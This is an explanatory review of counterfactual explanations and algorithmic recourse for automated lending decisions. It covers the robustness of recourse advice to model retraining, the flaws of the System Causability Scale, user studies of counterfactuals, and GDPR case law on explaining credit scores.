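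The equations are usually uncertain. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), by Karimi and three co-authors, describes the one algorithm that Chou and colleagues classified as causal. The algorithm still requires researchers to know which variables affect which, but not by how much. One version averages over many plausible equations, and another estimates an action's average effect instead of its effect on one person. In the loan example, the bank might recommend a rise of 8,000 to allow for applicants who pay off less debt than expected.

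### Advice for a life the bank can't see

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify four assumptions people make when they expect such explanations to be useful.

Advice based on a counterfactual explanation assumes that a change in an input corresponds to a clear action. Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant to earn more. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets the time in the job to zero, so the lender may refuse again. Waiting for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise than the lender specified might be enough. Six months of gruelling work for a raise would also be pointless if six more months in the job would have been enough anyway.

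Another assumption is that a distance measure based on other applicants' data can show which change is easier. Using different data, one lender might treat a year in the job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another might treat it as equivalent to $10,000, but neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for a particular applicant. An explanation that gives the easiest change can also hide the factor that mattered most. If a decision depended largely on race, an applicant who is told only about income may wrongly believe that the outcome was under their control.

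People also assume that the decision can be separated from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in their current job just to improve a loan application. Conversely, an explanation may omit what should stay the same. An applicant who hears only "earn more and owe less" might change careers in response, without knowing that the lender also considers how long applicants have held their jobs.

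The last assumption is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes, and is *monotonic*, meaning that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. A model might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five, so an applicant who waits too long would lose the advantage. Loans also come with different interest rates, and the changes that secure a high-interest loan may not secure a low-interest one.

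Some of these problems don't affect the imaginary bank, because its formula is monotonic and anyone who can see it can work out the effect of any combination of changes. But a lender with a secret model has to choose what to reveal. Barocas and colleagues point out that such a lender could give better advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade the applicant's privacy. Causal recourse has the same difficulty, since the bank can recommend a rise of 6,667 only if it knows what this applicant does with extra money.

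Offering several options, or letting applicants try different figures themselves, avoids some of the guesswork. The disadvantage for the lender is that enough answers would reveal its model.

### A better score or a better borrower

Advice that gets a loan approved may not make the applicant more likely to repay it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish *acceptance*, which reverses the model's decision, from *improvement*, which changes the real-world condition the model is meant to predict. In their view, advice that brings only acceptance amounts to recommending "fooling the predictor".

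Suppose again that debt is only a sign of an illness that makes people miss payments. A parent pays off the refused applicant's debt, and the score rises to 40. The bank approves the loan, but the applicant is as ill as before and just as likely to miss payments. This is bad for the bank and possibly for the applicant, who may be unable to repay the loan. It can happen without any dishonesty. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a more deliberate example, in which people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores.

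König and colleagues require their recommendations to lead to improvement, and they design the decision system to predict accurately both before and after people act. If it does, people who really improve can also expect to be accepted. This guarantee depends on correct causal knowledge of more than the bank's inputs. The equations that gave a rise of 6,667 describe how income affects debt, but not whether either affects repayment.

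Advice that improves only the score can also stop working. If many applicants clear their debts without becoming better at repaying, debt stops being a useful sign of risk. The bank's next model will then give it less weight, and clearing a debt will no longer be enough. Avasarala and colleagues simulated this cycle on partly synthetic loan data and on records from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients. They assumed that they knew the causal relationships and that people responded to each new model by taking the best action available. On the loan data, when people responded strongly, the model never settled under full retraining and the advice kept changing. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds. To predict which outcome to expect, a bank would need to know how strongly its own applicants respond.

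### When the bank retrains its model

Models also change for reasons unrelated to advice, since lenders regularly retrain them on new data. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) describe their study as the first attempt to measure how such changes affect advice. They trained a model on one set of data and generated advice for everyone it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same type on newer or different data and counted how many of those people it would still reject if they followed the advice.

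The share of advice that failed when a new model replaced the old one ranged from 0% to 100%. For bail decisions, the old model was trained on records from 1978 and the new one on records from 1980. Of the advice from Wachter and colleagues' method, 98% failed when the models were simple weighted sums, but only 0.5% failed when they were built from many decision trees. The weighted-sum models were 94% and 95% accurate, so low accuracy doesn't explain the failures. Advice based on a causal model could also fail. On German credit data that researchers had later corrected, none of it failed for one type of model, but 96% failed for another. A causal model of the applicants' finances can't predict how the bank's own model will change.

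This wide range shows that advice can fail badly, but not how often it fails in practice. In one of the tests, the first model was trained on data from about 130 students in Jordan and the second on data from about 120 in Kuwait, a much bigger change than most lenders would make.

Rawal and colleagues also showed mathematically that advice requiring a smaller change is more likely to fail, assuming that changes to the model are random and average out to zero. Searching for the *closest* counterfactual therefore tends to find the advice that is easiest to invalidate. In the loan formula, an income of 50 gives a score of exactly 40, so advice to earn 50 fails if the bank raises its threshold even slightly. Advice to earn 55 would still work at any threshold up to 45.

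Researchers have since developed methods for giving advice that still works after the model changes. An early one, ROAR, from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021), looks for advice that would still work after the most unfavourable model change within a set limit. Later methods make different assumptions about how the model will change, and their inventors usually tested them on changes they chose themselves, so the published success rates can't be compared.

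Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared several methods under the same model changes. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and altered each network in eight ways, such as retraining it on resampled data, adding or deleting data, changing its design, or slightly shifting its weights. The table shows results for HELOC, a set of credit records, averaged over 1,000 altered networks. "Size of change" is the average change per feature, measured in median absolute deviations.

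| Method | How it tries to make advice last | Advice that still works | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | It doesn't | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest neighbour | It doesn't; it copies the nearest approved case | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| ROAR | Prepares for the worst limited change to a simple imitation of the model | 92.7% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | Tests the advice against many small random shifts in the weights | 94.7% | 0.363 |
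| BetaRCE | Tests the advice on a group of retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | Certifies the advice against every small shift in the weights | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX (balanced) | Moves the advice towards an approved case that small changes don't affect | 100.0% | 0.959 |

The 52.1% for Wachter and colleagues' method is close to half. This is roughly what one would expect when advice stops right at the threshold, since a random change is about as likely to move the threshold one way as the other. RobX's advice always survived, but it required changes 2.2 times as large. At that ratio, the loan applicant would need a rise of 22,000 instead of 10,000.

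APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off, because its advice required the smallest changes and 94.7% of it still worked. But its success depended on the data and on how the network changed. On breast cancer data, 94% of its advice survived small shifts in the weights, but only 11% survived when the researchers retrained the network from a different random starting point. Small shifts altered about 1% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 5% for retraining on resampled data. A mathematical guarantee that covers only small shifts therefore gives little assurance that advice will survive the retraining a bank is likely to do. RNCE's guarantee also covers only small shifts, and Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute the method's success under retraining to how they retrained the networks, not to the guarantee.

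Success rates can also leave out the cases where a method fails from the start. On wine-quality data, more than a quarter of ROAR's advice didn't work on the original network. Of the advice that did, 93% still worked after the network changed, so only 68% of requests produced advice that worked both before and after the change.

Other recent methods let the lender decide how cautious to be. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a group of plausible models and has one adjustable setting, the average probability of approval they must give the recommended input. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) offers a guarantee that the advice will still work after a model change of a given size. In its example, the advice still works after a model trained on 70% of the data receives another 5%. The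 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work that computes regions of valid answers instead of single points, which would help people who can't hit an exact figure.

All eight kinds of change in Kostrzewa and Zięba's test start from the same dataset. None represents a recession, or applicants who behave differently from those of two years earlier, as in the bail data. RobX's 100% result might not hold under such changes.

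A lender could also solve the problem without new mathematics. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant comes back with an income of 50 and a debt of 5, the bank would have to approve the loan, even if its current model would reject the application. This would shift the risk of retraining from the applicant to the bank. The bank would then have a good reason to recommend changes that make people more likely to repay, because it would have to lend to everyone who made them.

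## How is understanding measured, and do counterfactuals improve it?

Advice doesn't help an applicant who misreads it, even if it remains valid after the bank retrains its model. Researchers mainly check whether people understand an explanation by asking them to rate it or by giving them a task that requires understanding. Ratings are quicker to collect, but people can give high ratings to explanations that teach them nothing.

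### The System Causability Scale

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger and colleagues proposed the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire that measures causability, which is how far an explanation gives someone causal understanding. They based it on the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire that John Brooke wrote in 1986 to measure quickly how usable people find a product. The causability scale also has ten statements, and people rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

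As an illustration, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from facts such as age, smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. The table shortens the statements.

| Statement | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The data covered all the relevant known causes in enough detail | 3 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in my work context | 5 |
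| 3. I could change how much detail I saw | 5 |
| 4. I needed no support to understand them | 5 |
| 5. They helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6. I could use them with what I already knew | 3 |
| 7. I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
| 8. Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| 10. They arrived promptly and efficiently | 5 |
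| **Total** | **43** |

The score of 43 ÷ 50 = 0.86 comes from one doctor's opinion of one tool. The example shows how to fill in the form, but it isn't evidence that the scale measures understanding.

Only statement 5 directly addresses whether the person understood any causes, and the other nine can easily outweigh it. Someone who reported learning nothing about causes, by strongly disagreeing with statement 5, but strongly agreed with everything else would get 46 points, a causability score of 0.92, which is higher than the doctor's.

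### Why 0.68 is not an average score

The scores look like percentages, but the lowest possible total is 10 out of 50, so the minimum is 0.2. Someone who answers "neutral" ten times scores 0.6. To put a total on a scale from 0 to 100, subtract the minimum and divide by the 40 points that people can actually vary:

rescaled score = (total − 10) ÷ 40 × 100

Ten neutral answers then become 50, the doctor's total of 43 becomes 82.5, and a score of 0.68 (a total of 34) becomes 60.

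Scores on the usability scale run from 0 to 100, and a large body of research puts the average at about 68. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* treats 0.68 as an average response on the causability scale and cites Holzinger and colleagues, who give the figure only for usability. The equivalent of 68 on the causability scale would be about 0.74. Even that wouldn't show what an average explanation scores, because the benchmark comes from people rating the usability of products.

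Careless answers also affect scores on the two questionnaires differently. Brooke alternated favourable statements with unfavourable ones, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use", whose scores are reversed. A person who ticks "agree" every time therefore gets 50 out of 100. In the causability scale every statement is favourable, so the same person scores 0.8, which is 75 after rescaling.

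Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that their order is meaningful but the gaps between them may not be equal. Adding the ratings up assumes that a 3 and a 5 are worth the same as two 4s, but the step from "neutral" to "agree" may be much larger than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Researchers can avoid this assumption by reporting how many people gave each answer to each statement.

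### Does the scale measure understanding?

Researchers disagree about how well tested the scale is. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls it "structured and validated" and says it is becoming more widely used. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) objects that the scale's designers aimed for brevity rather than absolute validity.

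An attempt to validate an Italian translation of the scale supports the more cautious view. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary. They calculated a ratio that is 1 if every expert says yes and 0 if only half do, and set the pass mark at 0.49. They removed statement 8, about how quickly most people would learn, because it scored 0.08. Statement 5, about causality, only just passed with 0.55. That score is puzzling, because with 15 experts the formula can give 0.47 or 0.60 but nothing in between. They then checked the wording with five students and left the scale's reliability over time for later research.

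This procedure tests whether experts think the statements belong in the questionnaire. To show that the scale measures causal understanding, researchers would also need to show that people who give higher ratings answer more causal questions correctly.

The concept study casts doubt on this. It tested models that first identify *concepts*, which are features people have names for, and then base their answer on them. In one part, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Each group's average causability score was between 0.71 and 0.78. One group saw an accurate model's advice with no explanation and still gave its explanations 0.74, so they were presumably rating their general impression of the system. In the other part, 12 people with expertise in dermatology gave a similar model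 0.68, and their average rating for the statement about causality was exactly neutral.

Other researchers have used the scale selectively. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* uses statements 2 and 8 to summarise the explainability of a web tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer. Neither statement mentions causes, and statement 8 is the one the Italian experts rejected. *APOLLO* (2024) used the scale for warnings about phishing emails, and describes it as a measure of the *perceived* quality of explanations, which is more accurate than calling it a measure of causability. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, domain experts filled in an adapted version after each round of a task, and their answers were then used to prompt detailed interview questions. This is probably the best use of the scale, because an interviewer can ask people who ticked "agree" what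 they understood.

Perceived quality also has several parts, and a single total score can hide differences between them. Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) developed their own scale in *How well can a large language model explain business processes* and found that giving the model richer information made its explanations seem more faithful but harder to interpret.

### Testing what people can do

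Instead of asking people for ratings, researchers can give them a task. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes three common kinds: predicting what the model will do, detecting its errors, and making better decisions with its help.

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, who earns 40 and owes 5, that an income of 50 would have been enough. A researcher who knows the formula (income minus twice the debt, with approval at 40 or above) could test the applicant's understanding like this:

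- **Prediction:** Would the bank approve someone who earns 60 and owes 12? The score is 60 − 24 = 36, so it would not. An applicant who thinks that anyone earning 50 gets a loan will answer wrongly.
- **Error detection:** The bank has refused someone who earns 55 and owes 5. Is that a mistake? It is, because the score is 45.
- **Decision:** Would it be better to earn 5 more or to clear the debt? Only clearing the debt raises the score to 40.

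The applicant can't answer the first and third questions from the explanation alone, because it doesn't cover how debt counts. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the applicant misunderstood the explanation or that the bank left too much out. A right answer can mislead too, because the applicant may have relied on general knowledge about banks. *Explanation Navigator* similarly notes that none of these tests directly establishes whether people understood the explanation itself, and that people often take a local explanation for a global one.

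Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that neither people's ratings of an AI system nor their ability to predict its decisions reliably shows how well they will make decisions with it. Researchers should therefore choose a test that matches the explanation's purpose.

### When ratings and performance diverge

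Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 Americans at what age imaginary people should claim Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and learned the best answer after each. A third received only these answers, a third also received "actionable" explanations with new information about how the best age depends on the circumstances, and the rest also received "placebic" explanations, which sounded like explanations but added nothing. Everyone then completed ten new scenarios without help.

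People who read the useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than people who read the empty ones. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which ones worked. The benefit over having no explanation was modest. People with useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy, but the reduction in their average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

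Warren, Keane and Byrne describe a similar result for a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules reported understanding the app better than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports an experiment with 41 people in which researchers distorted an explanation so that it cited features the model had not used, such as earlier jail terms. People were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model with this explanation as without it, although the model made the same wrong decisions in both cases.

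Taking a test can correct people's impressions of their own understanding. In work by Chromik and colleagues, cited by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had read explanations of single cases rated their understanding lower after trying to answer questions about the model. Researchers who use such ratings could therefore collect them after a test.

Explanations can still improve performance. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. Those who saw explanations as well as the AI's output identified defective products more precisely, and took no longer over each image. People can check a highlighted scratch immediately, but most can't check whether a lender is right to count debt twice. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports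 research in which explanations of individual predictions helped people no more than showing how confident the AI was. Any claim that explanations help needs to specify the task and what people would otherwise have seen.

### How few counterfactual methods had been tested on people

Counterfactual explanations became popular before researchers had much evidence that they help people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 117 papers describing 100 distinct methods for producing them. Only 36 of the papers (31%) included a user study. Only 25 (21%) tested the method they proposed in user studies, and 7 compared it with another method. Keane and colleagues add that many of the studies had too few participants, poor statistics or designs that nobody could reproduce.

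Most of the studies found counterfactuals more useful than no explanation. But researchers who proposed new methods usually justified the details, such as the distance measure, by intuition. Keane and colleagues knew of no study showing which distance measure matches what people regard as a small change. The preference for changing as few features as possible had little support either. When Förster and colleagues varied the number of changes, people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one.

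Researchers have since begun to test these assumptions. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) followed 41 people through realistic credit applications over two days, and its results support estimating the effort of each change separately for each person. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automated measures with 167 people's ratings of counterfactuals on qualities such as how satisfying they were. These studies can show which counterfactuals people prefer, but a different kind of experiment is needed to test whether people learn anything from them.

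### Counterfactuals compared with other explanations

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, gave 127 people a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on five facts including the person's weight and the units of alcohol they drank. People guessed the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only the decision. Everyone then guessed the app's decision in 40 new cases without feedback.

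Over both stages, people who read counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the control group was statistically significant. That difference is fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80, and choosing "over" every time would have been right half the time.

The ratings differed much more. People were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more when it gave counterfactuals. But neither satisfaction nor trust was significantly higher with counterfactuals than in the control group, so the result may reflect a dislike of the causal explanations. Such a dislike would be understandable, because people who have just read that John drank 4 units learn little from being told that he is over the limit because he drank 4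 units, whereas the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have been acceptable.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, made the causal and counterfactual explanations more alike by leaving out the alternative numbers. The causal explanation was that someone was over the limit "because she drank many units", and the counterfactual was that she would have been under it if she had drunk fewer. They also added an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, using the same underlying cases with unfamiliar labels so people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

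In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but predicted equally well with either. Familiarity with the topic made a larger difference, with 66% of predictions correct for drinking and 56% for chemicals.

In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. This time those who had read counterfactuals made more accurate decisions, meaning decisions that agreed with the app's. But counterfactuals led to better decisions in only 8 of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did in 6. Counterfactuals helped when the true answer was good news, such as being under the limit, while causal explanations helped when it was bad news. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation is more powerful when it mentions the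 bad outcome. A refused loan is bad news, so this result gives lenders little reason to expect a counterfactual to work better than a plain statement of the cause.

Celar and Byrne then repeated both experiments with 184 and 186 new people, but reversed all the apps' decisions so that every one was wrong. People's answers agreed with the faulty app less often for drinking than for chemicals, and they found the drinking app's explanations less helpful. They could apparently recognise errors about alcohol but not about chemical ratings. Applicants who know little about lending may be equally poor at noticing when a bank's explanation is wrong.

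*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) studied loans directly, although its 288 participants played the lender. Each person decided on eight applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with the prediction and one of four kinds of explanation (similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals). People found the counterfactuals less understandable, yet counterfactuals improved their overall accuracy, while feature attributions did not. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people rely on it more and reduced their mental effort. In the drink-driving study, by contrast, people rated counterfactuals higher than causal explanations but did not perform significantly better with them, so ratings can either underestimate or overestimate how much an explanation helps.

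The format of a counterfactual may also matter. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI. They compared no explanation, SHAP feature attributions, ordinary counterfactuals with exact values, and *interval* counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature. From an interval counterfactual, the loan applicant might learn that any income from 50 to 55 would be enough.

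The experiment had three stages:

1. People saw the AI's prediction and its explanation, and estimated the true price of 20 houses. Only those with interval counterfactuals did significantly better than people with no explanation.
2. They estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction for 20 more houses, before seeing either. No kind of explanation made a significant difference.
3. For 30 houses, they chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. Only interval counterfactuals made people choose the AI significantly more often, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

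Intervals did better than no explanation, but there were no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so Röber and colleagues go too far in calling this clear evidence that intervals are superior. Their claim that intervals improve understanding of the model is also too strong, because people in the first stage could get closer to the true price just by staying closer to the prediction they were shown. The second stage tested more directly whether people had learned how the AI worked, and the explanations didn't help there.

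Counterfactuals sometimes improve lay people's decisions, but there is little evidence that they teach people how a system behaves. The best evidence comes from the drink-driving study, where counterfactuals led to a few extra correct answers, but causal explanations did almost as well.

### Judges who ignored the counterfactuals

Experts might get more from a counterfactual because they know the subject. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested this with eight sitting state judges from two regions of the United States. The judges had 3 to 26.5 years of experience, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine facts about a defendant, such as age, previous convictions and missed court dates, to score the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial.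 A local framework turns the scores into a recommendation, from simple release to much stricter conditions.

The researchers interviewed each judge by video for about an hour. They presented invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa and asked the judges to think aloud while deciding on release. After each decision, the judges saw counterfactuals listing single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could then change their decision. The researchers hoped the judges would notice how sensitive the tool was to such changes. If the recommendation depended on one old conviction, for instance, a judge might look into that conviction or trust the recommendation less.

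At first the judges mistook the counterfactuals for new facts. One saw a version with one missed court date instead of two and asked whether that was now the defendant's record. Others were confused because the same defendant seemed to have become both more and less risky. Outside an experiment, this misunderstanding could lead a judge to jail someone for a conviction that never happened.

Once the judges realised that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them. The question in the paper's title is one judge's response. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of the remaining four judges could then explain a counterfactual well, but they still didn't use them in their decisions. They seem to have understood the explanation but considered it irrelevant, which a comprehension test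 alone would not have shown.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is partly responsible. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. The study's counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's past record, which nobody could alter, to show how the tool worked. One judge saw a use for them, saying that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change would raise doubts about "the underlying math".

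The judges' attitude to the tool probably mattered too. Several paid more attention to the charge and the defendant's record than to the risk scores, and one claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. Explaining a recommendation can't change much if the judge already disregards it. The study was small and used invented cases, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals are useless to judges in general. A judge's position also differs from that of a refused applicant, who may be able to change the facts that the explanation mentions.

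### Letting people try changes themselves

People can also explore counterfactuals themselves. In the concept study, some participants could use sliders to change the concepts the model had detected and see how its answer changed. Just seeing the concepts helped blackjack players choose better moves. With the more accurate model, players who saw the concepts made the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw no explanation. Players who used the sliders agreed with the model more often, but their moves were not significantly better than other players'. The sliders may therefore have increased players' trust in the model more than their skill.

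The 12 dermatology experts each diagnosed ten images as either a dangerous skin cancer or a harmless growth, and could use sliders while doing so. The model was right about 70% of these images. When the experts left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which suggests that they trusted it too much. When they moved a slider, they agreed with the model's original answer only 65.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that the sliders helped experts adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But experts may have used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the answer, so the sliders may not have caused the lower agreement. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. Since all 12 had sliders available, the study can't show how well they would have done without them.

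## What explanations does the law require?

Several laws require organisations to explain automated decisions, even if no one has shown that people understand the explanations. The most important in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It places these duties on the *controller*, the party responsible for processing personal data. For example, a bank might use a program that approves loans when income minus twice the debt is at least 40,000. If the program refuses an applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 5,000, the bank is the controller.

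### The GDPR's articles and its recital

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The bank may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention an explanation.

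Articles 13 to 15 are about information, and they apply at different times:

- **Article 13** applies when the bank collects data from the applicant, and requires it to provide the information at that moment.
- **Article 14** applies when the bank gets the data from somewhere else, such as a credit agency, and normally allows it up to a month.
- **Article 15** is the right of access, which lets the applicant ask at any time.

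Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use the same words about automated decisions. A controller that makes decisions of the kind described in Article 22 must give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the "envisaged consequences" of the processing.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of an automated decision only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they can't create a duty on their own. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by Article 22. It also lists safeguards that people should have, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

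### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Goodman and Flaxman started the dispute in 2016 with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They wrote that the new law would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least cover how the input features relate to the predictions.

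Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They accepted that people would have a right to learn how a system works in general, but argued that they would have no right to learn why it reached a particular decision. They based this argument on three features of the regulation's text.

Recital 71 includes an explanation among its safeguards, but Article 22 does not. The omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament's draft had put the explanation in the binding article and negotiators moved it to the recital in the final talks. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so the "logic involved" in those articles can only be the logic of the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and it would be odd for them to mean something different there.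 "Envisaged consequences" refers to what the processing might lead to, not to the reasons for a refusal that has already happened.

In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) answered that this argument gives too little weight to the word "meaningful". The information has to mean something to the person who receives it, so they interpreted the requirement by its purpose, which is to let people use their other rights. An applicant can't contest a refusal without some idea of the reason for it. They also doubted that explaining a system can be separated from explaining its decisions. Anyone who fully understands a system that always gives the same output for the same input can work out why it made a particular decision, as an applicant could with the bank's formula.

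In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé also found a right in Article 15. They pointed out that people can make an access request after a decision, when there is something specific to explain. This seems the best answer to the argument from repeated words, because the same phrase can require different information at different times, just as "tell me the score" has a different answer before and after a match.

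Official guidance partly supported the sceptics' view. The EU's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, revised their guidelines on automated decisions in February 2018. They told controllers to find simple ways to describe the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but wrote that Article 15 concerns the envisaged consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".

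Edwards and Veale (2017) thought both sides expected too much of a right to explanation. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* they argued that this right would rarely give people a real remedy, because it leaves each person to find and challenge problems alone. They had more hope for duties that don't depend on complaints, such as impact assessments and certification.

The sceptics had the better textual argument on Article 22, since the legislature had considered a right to an explanation and left it out of the binding text. Article 15 was much less clear, and courts later based the right on it.

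### Who makes the decision, the bank or the credit agency?

Judges had to decide whom Article 15 binds before they could say what it requires. Many lenders don't calculate credit scores themselves, and in Germany they often buy them from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. If a refused applicant asked the bank for reasons, the bank would say that the score came from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would say that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision.

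The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe her an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The Society for Computers and Law's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies are contrary to GDPR* reports that scoring of this kind is "prohibited in principle", so an agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

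The CJEU only interprets EU law, and national courts apply its interpretation to the facts. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the question, ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA must give individual explanations. As PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports, the case concerned a consumer with a score of 85.96% whose loan application failed. SCHUFA had not explained which factors produced the score or how much each one counted. The court's decision requires the data protection authority to make SCHUFA disclose more.

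### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient, yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. To understand this contradiction, she needed to know how her own data had been used, which a general description of the scoring method could not have explained.

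An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to say adequately why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this decision then needed to know exactly what the company should hand over, and it appointed an expert. The SAFE Finance Blog lists what the expert wanted:

- the personal data from which the company built the model's input features
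- exactly how the model turned those features into a score
- the value of each feature for CK
- the ranges of raw data that would have produced the same feature values
- a list of other people whom the company had scored by the same rules.

The ranges are easy to overlook but can matter a great deal. Suppose the loan bank rounded every income down to the nearest ten before using its formula. An applicant whose income rose from 40 to 49 would still count as earning 40, and wouldn't understand why the score hadn't changed without knowing about the rounding. The list of other people would have let CK check whether the company treated similar customers alike, but it would also have included strangers' information.

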